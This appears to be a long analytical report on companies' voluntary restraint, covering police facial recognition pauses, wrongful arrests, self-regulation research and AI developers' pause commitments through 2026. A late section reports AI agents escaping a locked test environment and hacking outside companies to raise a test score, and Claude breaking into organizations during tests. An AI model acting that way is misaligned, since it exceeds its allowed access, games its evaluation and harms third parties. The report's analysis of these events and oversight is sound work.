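Agencies ran about 60,000 of the 63,000 searches before they required any facial recognition training. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 employees who had used one of the services had completed the training.

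Three of the seven agencies had stopped using such services by April 2023, but the pauses do not explain why. The Secret Service stopped two months before IBM's announcement, and all three had been using Clearview. ATF officials said that even after the agency stopped, its agents worked on joint investigations with state and local police who might run searches. As of March 2026, neither ATF nor the Drug Enforcement Administration had assessed the risks of using outside systems, a step GAO had recommended almost five years earlier.

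### Facial recognition on agents' phones

Facial recognition use has grown most visibly among immigration agents. In January 2026, officials said that agents had used their phone app, Mobile Fortify, more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. This figure comes from the agency itself and may include repeated scans of one person, but it exceeds GAO's count for seven agencies over two and a half years.

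CBP developed the app during the Biden administration, and at first only Border Patrol agents near the southern border used it. Biometric Update's *DHS surveillance spending tops $2.9B as domestic enforcement architecture expands* attributes the app to NEC, so NEC presumably supplied at least the facial recognition. NEC was already a leading supplier to police in 2020 and had said publicly that it would continue supplying them.

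An agent photographs someone, and the Department of Homeland Security's face-scanning app compares the picture with government databases. Those databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), though many people appear more than once. The department says it has "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on the data. According to an internal document cited in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*, people cannot decline a scan, and the department keeps the scans for 15 years, whether or not the person is a citizen. Illinois and Chicago cited the app in a lawsuit in January 2026.

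Contracts confirm that spending grew, but they don't show whether searches did. The Brennan Center for Justice found that the department had committed about $1.1 billion to biometric programs since January 2021. Much of that money went to central databases and to collecting fingerprints and photographs from immigration applicants, so only part of it bought facial recognition for agents. Between January 1 and July 26, 2026, the department committed about $805 million to all the surveillance technology in the analysis, more than in any full year from 2021 to 2025.

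Some of this money has gone to Clearview. ICE signed a contract with the company, according to Axios' *ICE windfall from Trump megabill fuels surveillance juggernaut* (2025), and CBP followed with one worth $225,000. In 2023, officials told GAO that ICE used Clearview only for criminal investigations, not to enforce immigration law. By August 2026, court documents showed that Homeland Security Investigations had used Clearview while gathering intelligence on groups that organized or discussed protests in Minnesota, according to Biometric Update's *The expanding role of face biometrics, for better and for worse*.

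Some local police also had access to the app by June 2026, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). A privacy document that ICE approved in September 2025 describes a version for state and local officers whom the agency has authorized to enforce immigration law. More than 1,000 agencies could receive it, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

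The local version of the app searches more than 250 million records and replies by text. The message tells the officer either not to detain the person for ICE or to contact the agency with a reference code. The officer does not get a list of candidates to compare. At a false match rate of one in ten million, a search of 250 million records would return 25 wrong people on average, so the app must use a much stricter threshold or narrow the search.

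An officer with the app does not need their department to have a contract with a facial recognition company. The federal government now supplies the technology, and Amazon's and Microsoft's policies do not affect what it provides.

### Where police stopped

Police use of facial recognition fell in some places, mostly because of laws. According to Dillon's complaint, at least twenty jurisdictions have banned police from using it, including Minneapolis, Jackson in Mississippi, and King County in Washington. Milwaukee's police chief imposed a moratorium less than 24 hours after his department admitted using the technology, WUWM reported. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had closed its accounts with its only outside supplier by August 2023.

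Washington County remains the only agency publicly known to have stopped using facial recognition because of a corporate pause. Many more agencies like it would have to stop to offset the use of a single federal app, which has been used 100,000 times.

### Fifteen known wrongful arrests

By July 2026, lawyers for the ACLU had counted 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Robert Dillon is one of them. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An employee at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance pictures through facial recognition, which returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a possible match.

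According to the ACLU of Florida, an employee had told police that the suspect was a regular customer, and a search of license plate readers had not found Dillon's vehicles nearby. The complaint alleges that the investigating officer left this out of his arrest warrant application. A witness had picked Dillon from a photo lineup, but a lineup built around a lookalike is weak confirmation. Witnesses chose the wrong person from a lineup in more than half of the 15 cases.

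Not counting an older, disputed Florida case, the complaint names 14 of the 15. The remaining arrest was probably in Nevada, which is on the ACLU of Florida's list of states but matches none of the names. Police made three of the 14 arrests before June 2020 and 11 after. The pauses therefore did not end false arrests, but these counts don't prove that such arrests became more common, because reporters and lawyers were looking harder for them by then.

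The count is certainly too low. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman wanted by mistake in Maryland, in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Other cases may never become public. One man facing drug charges in Florida did not learn that police had used facial recognition until he questioned the detectives under oath, according to Boghani (2020), in *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement*.

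The public record identifies the software in only some of these cases:

- Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit followed a search on a state system from DataWorks Plus, which used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing.
- Police in Louisiana used Clearview in the case of Randal Quran Reid, who had never been to the state.
- The Pinellas County system produced the match in Dillon's case and in one other Florida arrest.
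- Christopher Gatlin alleges that Rekognition produced his.

No single vendor stands out, and police made similar mistakes whichever software they used. Detectives treated a lead from the software as an identification without checking it. When one supplier withdraws, departments can make the same mistake with another supplier's product.

For its 2025 investigation *Arrested by AI*, the Washington Post reviewed records from 23 police departments that had documented their use of facial recognition in detail. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. The 23 were not a random sample. Departments that keep and release good records may well be more careful than average, in which case arresting people this way is more common elsewhere, but the review cannot establish that. The arrests were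 also not necessarily all wrong.

### The police case for the technology

Police argue that facial recognition gives them a lead when they have no other. GAO describes an investigation into child sexual abuse images in which agents took a still of the abuser's face and searched for it on a commercial service. One result led to a public social media profile. With that and other evidence, they found the man, who pleaded guilty and received 35 years in prison.

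In Philadelphia, a search using video of a man suspected of burning a state police vehicle led ATF agents to a social media profile with a phone number. The agents obtained a warrant for the phone's location records, which placed it at the scene, and the man confessed. Police lacked this corroboration in Dillon's case, where the location evidence they already had pointed away from him.

Officials similarly argue that Mobile Fortify speeds up arrests and reduces the number of people with legal status whom agents detain by mistake. That is plausible for someone without papers on them whose record is in the database, but less reassuring for someone the app matches to the wrong record. The officials gave no figures for either group.

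Successful cases show that facial recognition can help, but not how often it does. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told WUWM that there are no good records of how many cases police have used it in or how those cases turned out. That makes it hard even for experts to tell a city whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Two studies, both led by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson of Georgia State University, have tried to measure the effects of police facial recognition across American cities. The first, from 2022, found larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates in cities whose police used the technology. The second, from 2024, compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell after police adopted it, while the racial gap in arrests for violent crimes did not widen.

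The findings are compatible because the first study covered arrests more broadly, but neither study is strong evidence. Cities did not adopt the technology at random, and a department that buys facial recognition may also be buying cameras and hiring analysts, which could reduce crime or change arrests by themselves. The researchers also had to know when each department started using the technology, and departments such as Milwaukee's have hidden that. The second study's data end in 2020, so they don't cover the years of the pauses, when the software became more accurate and Clearview's gallery grew twentyfold.

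### Axon's decision on body cameras

Axon makes Tasers and most of the body cameras that American police wear. In June 2019, a year before the other pauses, it accepted its ethics board's advice not to put face matching on its cameras. The board of outside experts had concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify this use. It wanted far greater accuracy, equal performance across races and genders, and evidence of real benefits before anyone deployed it. It also said no city should adopt the technology without an open, democratic decision.

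Axon's conditions were more specific than Microsoft's "national law", and many could be tested. Axon's decision also mattered more because it led the body camera market, so police who wanted face matching on their cameras could not simply switch to an equally good supplier. Its main rival, Motorola Solutions, also held back. Live facial recognition on body cameras remained rare in the United States for the next six years, while searches of stored photographs spread.

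Axon's restraint was only part of the reason for that. California banned the practice for three years, and moving cameras take poor pictures of faces, which would have discouraged some buyers. But the comparison suggests that a company's restraint has more effect when the company controls the equipment.

Axon's restraint did not last. Most of its ethics board resigned in 2022 over the company's plan for drones armed with Tasers. The dispute had nothing to do with facial recognition, but the resignations removed the people best placed to enforce the 2019 conditions. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that check faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people, the Associated Press reported. Up to 50 officers took part.

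Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial early field research rather than a product launch. The company said the technology had become more accurate, which addresses one of the board's conditions. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, told the Associated Press he worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and outside review. No new law prompted the change, and Axon had not promised to wait for one.

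### What the three companies kept selling to police

The pauses did not cover the companies' other police business, some of which was far larger than their facial recognition sales. Microsoft helped build the Domain Awareness System, which the New York police have used since 2012 to combine data from license plate readers, video cameras and other sources. The department was set to spend $31.4 million on it in 2020, according to a letter from campaigners that Fortune reported.

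Microsoft said in April 2019 that it had agreed to sell facial recognition to an American prison. Its June 2020 pledge covered police departments and did not mention prisons.

Amazon's largest connection to local police was through its Ring cameras. In his letter, Gomez asked about reports that Amazon had surveillance partnerships with more than 1,350 police departments. These were almost certainly Ring partnerships. By comparison, only two agencies are known to have tried Rekognition. Ring let police request footage from camera owners through its app until January 2024, and in 2025 it brought back a version of the feature through a partnership with Axon. In December 2025, Ring added facial recognition to its home cameras so that owners could label regular visitors. Amazon's pause does not cover this feature, which is for homeowners rather than police searches.

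## Whether voluntary restraint helps or hinders legislation

The pauses prevented very few police searches, so their biggest effect, if any, was probably on the chance that a law would pass. Economists and political scientists have studied similar cases for decades, mostly in polluting industries. Some argue that companies restrain themselves to prevent stricter rules, while others expect a company that has restrained itself to want a law that binds its rivals too.

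### How a little restraint can head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled forestalling as a game between polluting firms and the consumers who buy their goods and suffer from their pollution. It has three steps:

1. The firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, possibly none. They cannot take the cut back later.
2. The consumers see the cut and decide whether to campaign for a law. A campaign costs them time and money, because they have to learn about the problem, agree on a strategy and then lobby. If they go ahead, the firms lobby against them, and the two sides' efforts determine how large an extra cut the law requires.
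3. The firms produce and sell their goods under whatever limits result.

Let *V* be the voluntary cut, *M* the extra cut a law would add, *C* the cost of campaigning and *U* the value consumers put on a cut of a given size. Consumers won't campaign if *U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*V* + *M*) − *C*. Firms can therefore avoid a campaign by offering less than a law would require, as long as the extra cut is worth no more to consumers than the cost of campaigning for it.

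Suppose a law would be worth $100 to each consumer and campaigning for it would cost each of them $30. Winning would leave them $70 better off, so a voluntary cut worth about $70 would keep them from campaigning. If campaigning cost $60, a cut worth about $40 would be enough. (The real figures would be somewhat higher, because a voluntary cut also increases the total cut that a campaign would win.) If campaigning cost more than $100, the firms would face no law even if they did nothing. If it cost almost nothing, the firms might find it cheaper to fight the campaign than to prevent it with a voluntary cut.

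Firms that can't coordinate also find it harder to forestall legislation, because each would rather let the others pay for the cut. They can still forestall it, but only when campaigning is fairly expensive.

In a 1998 version of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release was then unregulated. American factories cut their releases of these chemicals by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with more members had lower releases per dollar of industrial output, even after the researchers allowed for income, population and the possibility that pollution affects membership. This is decent evidence that the threat of a law makes firms restrain themselves, but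 it doesn't show that their restraint then prevented a law, which is what matters for the facial recognition pauses.

Forestalling legislation isn't necessarily bad for the public in this model. Under its main assumptions, consumers who don't campaign for legislation are better off than if they had, because they get much of the benefit without paying for a campaign. This result depends on the firms being unable to reverse their voluntary commitments.

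The timing of the pauses fits the theory, since Amazon announced its pause just as Congress seemed ready to act. Most of the other evidence fits poorly. Amazon could resume sales to police after a year, and a promise that a company can withdraw is worth less to campaigners than a law with the same terms. The pauses also removed little of what campaigners objected to, since most police departments bought their software from other companies, and campaigners kept asking for a law.

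The companies with the most to lose from a law, such as NEC and Clearview AI, kept selling facial recognition to police. They would have benefited if the other companies' pauses had made Congress less likely to pass one.

Amazon may have hoped its pause would forestall a law, but it probably did not succeed. Congress passed no such law after the pauses, but it had passed none before them, so its inaction is weak evidence either way.

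### Experiments on voters and officials

A pause might still hurt a law's chances if it convinced less committed people that the problem was under control. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, with experiments on voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. When firms adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programs, all three groups became less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

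According to Malhotra's summary for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), firms that act first may signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that burdensome rules are unnecessary.

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies on politically contested corporate practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Announcing that companies had changed their practices could increase public support for a law, although the effect depended on people's politics.

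These results may be compatible, because the two teams asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than what the firms had done, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring everyone to do what the firms had done. For example, a supermarket's switch to cage-free eggs might convince a shopper both that a cage-free law is practical and that a ban on egg farming would be excessive.

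If that is right, the pauses should have helped the case for a moratorium on police use, which would have required every vendor to do roughly what Amazon had done itself, and hurt the case for a permanent ban. The sponsors of the Moratorium Act cited the companies' pledges in 2020, which is a little evidence for the first effect. The pauses probably did little to forestall a ban, because the main police vendors did not take part. Generalizing from eggs to policing is also doubtful, since voters who want police to have facial recognition may see a pause as a company abandoning public safety rather than setting an example.

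Legislators may respond differently from voters. Druckman and Valdes ran a survey experiment with state legislators on "private politics", in which activists and companies settle an issue without the government (*How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, 2019). When a constituent's message mentioned private politics, Republicans were less likely to say they would act or change their position, and members of both parties were less likely to engage with the constituent. The researchers suggest this is because legislators get less credit for change in such cases and may feel less needed.

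Republican support for federal limits on facial recognition faded after June 2020, as this experiment would suggest. But by then the issue had become part of a partisan fight over police reform, which is a much more obvious cause. State legislators, who were the subjects of the experiment, were also more active than Congress in the year after the pauses.

### When a restrained company wants its rivals bound

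Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons a firm might cut pollution voluntarily. One is to deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards. Another is to encourage tighter standards, because they "raise rivals' costs". A firm that has already paid to clean up loses little when the law makes everyone do it, and its dirtier competitors lose a lot.

The same logic could apply to a company that has stopped selling to police, but of the three companies, only Microsoft had made resuming sales conditional on a law. It had a reason to want a law that bound its rivals to the same rules, but not to want a ban, which would have left it with no police customers.

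Microsoft provides the best evidence for this account. Brad Smith warned of a race to the bottom in 2018, and the company supported Washington State's law and later asked the incoming Biden administration for federal rules. But most of this came before June 2020, so it doesn't show that the pause made Microsoft lobby harder. The lobbying record since then shows no great effort by Microsoft or Amazon to get a federal law.

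The most likely reason is that the pauses cost the companies almost nothing. This made the pauses easy to promise, but it also removed the expected incentive to lobby for a law. A company that was losing $50 million a year to its rivals would have a strong reason to spend money on getting them regulated.

Amazon lobbied against Portland's proposed restrictions in 2019. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) considered such resistance unsurprising, since companies can lose a lot of money if regulation reduces demand.

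A pause can also help a law by showing that a rule is workable. Amazon and Microsoft have kept their restrictions for more than six years without obvious harm to their businesses, so a large cloud company would struggle to argue that it could not survive a ban on police sales. But the main objection to a ban comes from police, who say they would solve fewer crimes. The pauses could not test that claim because departments could still buy from other vendors.

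*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds activists' boycotts to the theory. In its model, a company facing an active regulator restrains itself to forestall public rules, while activists keep boycotting to make those rules more likely. Without an active regulator, the company restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and the activists gain while the company loses.

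Different halves of this model may apply to Amazon's two decisions. Congress looked ready to act in June 2020, when Amazon announced its pause. By May 2021, when Amazon extended the pause, the police reform bill had stalled and bad publicity was probably the bigger threat.

According to *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A regulator who thinks a company may fix a problem voluntarily has some reason to wait, so voluntary restraint may slow legislation.

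### Promises that nobody enforces

A voluntary measure that forestalls a law does the most damage when it doesn't work. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, examines Responsible Care, a large voluntary program that the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. The program followed a decade of falling public trust and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people.

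Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

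King and Lenox used federal records of toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated each plant's expected pollution, given its size and products. They then combined the plants' results by company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and they then improved more slowly than companies outside the program. Their slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that check was weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. Toxic emissions in the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, but the safest conclusion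 is that the program did not measurably speed up its members' progress.

The nuclear industry's safety institute, backed by a federal regulator, seems to have done better. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessments of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. The chemical industry later moved in that direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification.

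In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discusses three general weaknesses of self-regulation programs: adverse selection, where bad performers join for cover; moral hazard, where members don't do what they promised; and free riding, where companies benefit from other companies' efforts.

The pauses had these problems to different degrees. There is little sign that the worst performers joined for cover, because the heaviest suppliers of police stayed out and were free riders instead. IBM and Microsoft could keep their promises by not selling, which is much easier to do and to check than cutting pollution. Amazon relied on its customers to obey a contract term, with no routine check that they did. This arrangement most resembles Responsible Care, and Christopher Gatlin's lawsuit alleges the kind of failure one would expect from it.

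King and Lenox also describe a "smoke screen" effect, in which a shared standard makes companies look alike and hides the weak ones. The three companies never agreed on a shared standard, but people treated their promises as if they had. Amazon's one-year pause probably looked stronger because it came two days after IBM's exit.

### How scholars have judged the pauses

*A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (2021) reports that the protests led IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to stop providing facial recognition to law enforcement "altogether", which overlooks Amazon's exceptions and the doubt about whether federal agencies were covered. The paper treats the withdrawals as part of a struggle over whether people accept the technology as legitimate, and argues that industry, government and civil society need to agree more for its use to grow. On that view, a law would help facial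 recognition spread. Campaigners for a ban would agree, and would see this as a reason to oppose a mild law.

*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) credits activists with getting the companies to scale back. It is much harsher about other kinds of self-regulation, such as Google's short-lived ethics board and the report from Axon's ethics board, and suggests that they may look useful while they "performatively obscure more pressing problems". This criticism applies less well to the pauses, which at least took a product away from some customers, but it fits how Amazon later cited its pause to shareholders who were worried about Rekognition.

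In a revised version of their 2019 paper on the effects of their audits, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji described the pauses as a sign that the industry increasingly acknowledged the limitations and risks of its products. This seems too generous, because the companies gave up so little. They may have accepted the criticism or wanted to avoid bad publicity in a month of protests.

Buolamwini and Raji had better evidence that their work influenced the political debate. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, credits Gender Shades with making the public aware of the risk of bias and giving companies and regulators a way to measure it.

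The two researchers also acknowledged that a narrow audit can lead companies to improve their software only for the groups and tasks it tests. They agreed with other critics that even accurate software would need new rules. Their audits helped make the case for a law, but companies could also fix the problems the audits found without new legislation.

### A rough estimate of the net effect

If the companies that paused supplied a share *s* of the facial recognition police used, and a fraction *r* of that use moved to rivals, total police use would fall by *s*(1 − *r*). With *s* at 5% and *r* at 90%, it would fall by 0.5%. These figures are illustrative, and the companies' real share was probably well below 5%.

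| Share held by companies that paused (*s*) | Fraction that moves to rivals (*r*) | Fall in total police use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 30% | 90% | 3% |

The fall in police use can never be larger than *s*, even if no department finds another supplier. If police use was rising by 10% a year, that growth would cancel out a fall of 0.5% in less than three weeks.

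The pauses' effect on the chance of a law could outweigh their direct effect on police use. Suppose a federal law would have cut police use by half. Each percentage point by which the pauses changed its chance of passing would then change expected police use by 0.5%, as much as the whole direct effect in the 5% and 90% example. Lowering the chance from 10% to 8% would do twice as much harm as the direct effect did good, while raising it to 12% would bring the total benefit to three times the direct effect. The evidence isn't nearly precise enough to detect a change of two points, so it's uncertain whether the pauses did more good than harm. They probably did little to either lower or raise the chance of a law, since they didn't satisfy campaigners and didn't cost the companies enough to make them push for one.

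The calculation also leaves out norms and reputation. A pause by well-known companies may have made city councils more comfortable with a ban, or made police chiefs nervous about signing a contract with any vendor. Washington County's decision to stop using facial recognition altogether may be an example. But a pause can also improve a company's reputation without changing much else, and make journalists and shareholders less likely to ask what it still sells to police.

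A count of searches also doesn't measure how much harm they do. A department that replaced Rekognition with one of the best algorithms from NEC or Idemia might have made fewer false matches, while one that moved to Clearview's far larger gallery might have made more. The table would show no change in either case, although the risk to an innocent person could be very different.

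## AI developers' promises to hold back until rules exist, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Microsoft's 2020 pause, none of the main promises of restraint by developers of advanced AI has depended on a law. The closest is a 2023 promise by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it gave up most of that promise, partly because rivals might not pause and the federal government had done little. Later that year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the government to help slow the whole industry.

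### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the policy relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work could not keep up.

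Amazon and Microsoft had kept a finished product from one kind of customer, while Anthropic promised to stop making and releasing stronger models for anyone, including itself, if it lacked the safeguards for them. Anthropic could end a pause by building those safeguards, whatever Congress did. But it described them in detail only for its first few levels of capability and left the later levels largely undefined, though these covered the most powerful models, for which a pause would matter most.

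Anthropic loosened the details several times, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

- In October 2024 it kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but replaced fixed tests with a more general duty to argue that a model was far enough from a danger threshold. It also allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three.
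- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before its models got there.
- In May 2025 it narrowed the list of attackers that its security had to stop, leaving out sophisticated insiders. It activated that level of safeguards the same month.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some are convincing. For example, it said that testing every three months had made teams test often rather than well. But the company was deciding how strict its own conditions should be while its models were getting closer to them.

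### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that found security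 against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

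The company still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

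Neither promise covers a situation in which several developers are closely matched and at least one has weak safeguards. That situation is probably the most likely one, and the one in which a pause would set Anthropic back the most. The July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic judges whether either situation applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting a trust that helps govern the company. The new version adds some outside scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, give it to independent reviewers. They can criticize the report publicly but cannot stop a model. Still, neither Amazon nor Microsoft offered anything similar for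 its police clause.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes Anthropic's old policy as a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense of the rewrite on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account.

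The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises could be trusted.

The critics have a good case. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so it could have foreseen that pausing alone might achieve little and said so in the first version. In its defense, it changed the promise openly and explained why. It could instead have kept the old wording and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, which outsiders would have found harder to notice.

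The policy also had some effect before the rewrite. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. This is better evidence that voluntary restraint can lead to law than anything from the 2020 pauses, although it comes from the company itself. However, the laws mainly require publication, and the promise to pause did not spread in the same way.

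### Pauses after the incidents of summer 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

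Anthropic then found that Claude had broken into three organizations during tests. It paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

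These were real halts, but each company chose when to stop and restart, and neither had promised in advance to stop for that reason. Waiting for a law would also have made little sense when the problem was a faulty test environment, which engineers could repair in weeks.

Earlier in the year, in a move closer to Amazon's pause, Anthropic had withheld its most powerful model on safety grounds and later released a version of it, The Next Web reported. No new law on such models had passed in between. Anthropic decided for itself when the model was safe enough to sell, as Amazon could with Rekognition.

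### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a one-sentence statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. By early August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

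The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, such as a way for each company to check that the others were complying. They did not promise to stop anything or ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but did not say how anyone would know when that point had come.

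Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had earlier proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause together when a model failed. One obstacle is competition law, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, treat this as a real risk for AI companies. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft avoided the problem in 2020 by announcing separate decisions, but those decisions could not bind NEC or Clearview AI.

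### What Amodei asked for

Amodei had complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions moved far too slowly for a technology advancing this fast. In September he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed three steps:

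1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

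Anthropic committed only to the first step, under which people can watch but the company withholds nothing. Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook".

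On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to build stronger AI, and limits on the general pace of development. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the government would also block companies from training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

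That last proposal closely resembles the rule Anthropic set for itself in 2023. Amodei was asking the government to impose on every leading developer a commitment his company would no longer make alone. The two positions are consistent if the problem is competition, because a rule that binds everyone removes the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own.

He also announced some voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It would also try a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic was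 also pausing general releases, but had kept releasing updates to its best models in recent months, so it is unclear how much the company held back.

### Promises and requests

| Statement | Promise or request? | What Anthropic holds back | Until when | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
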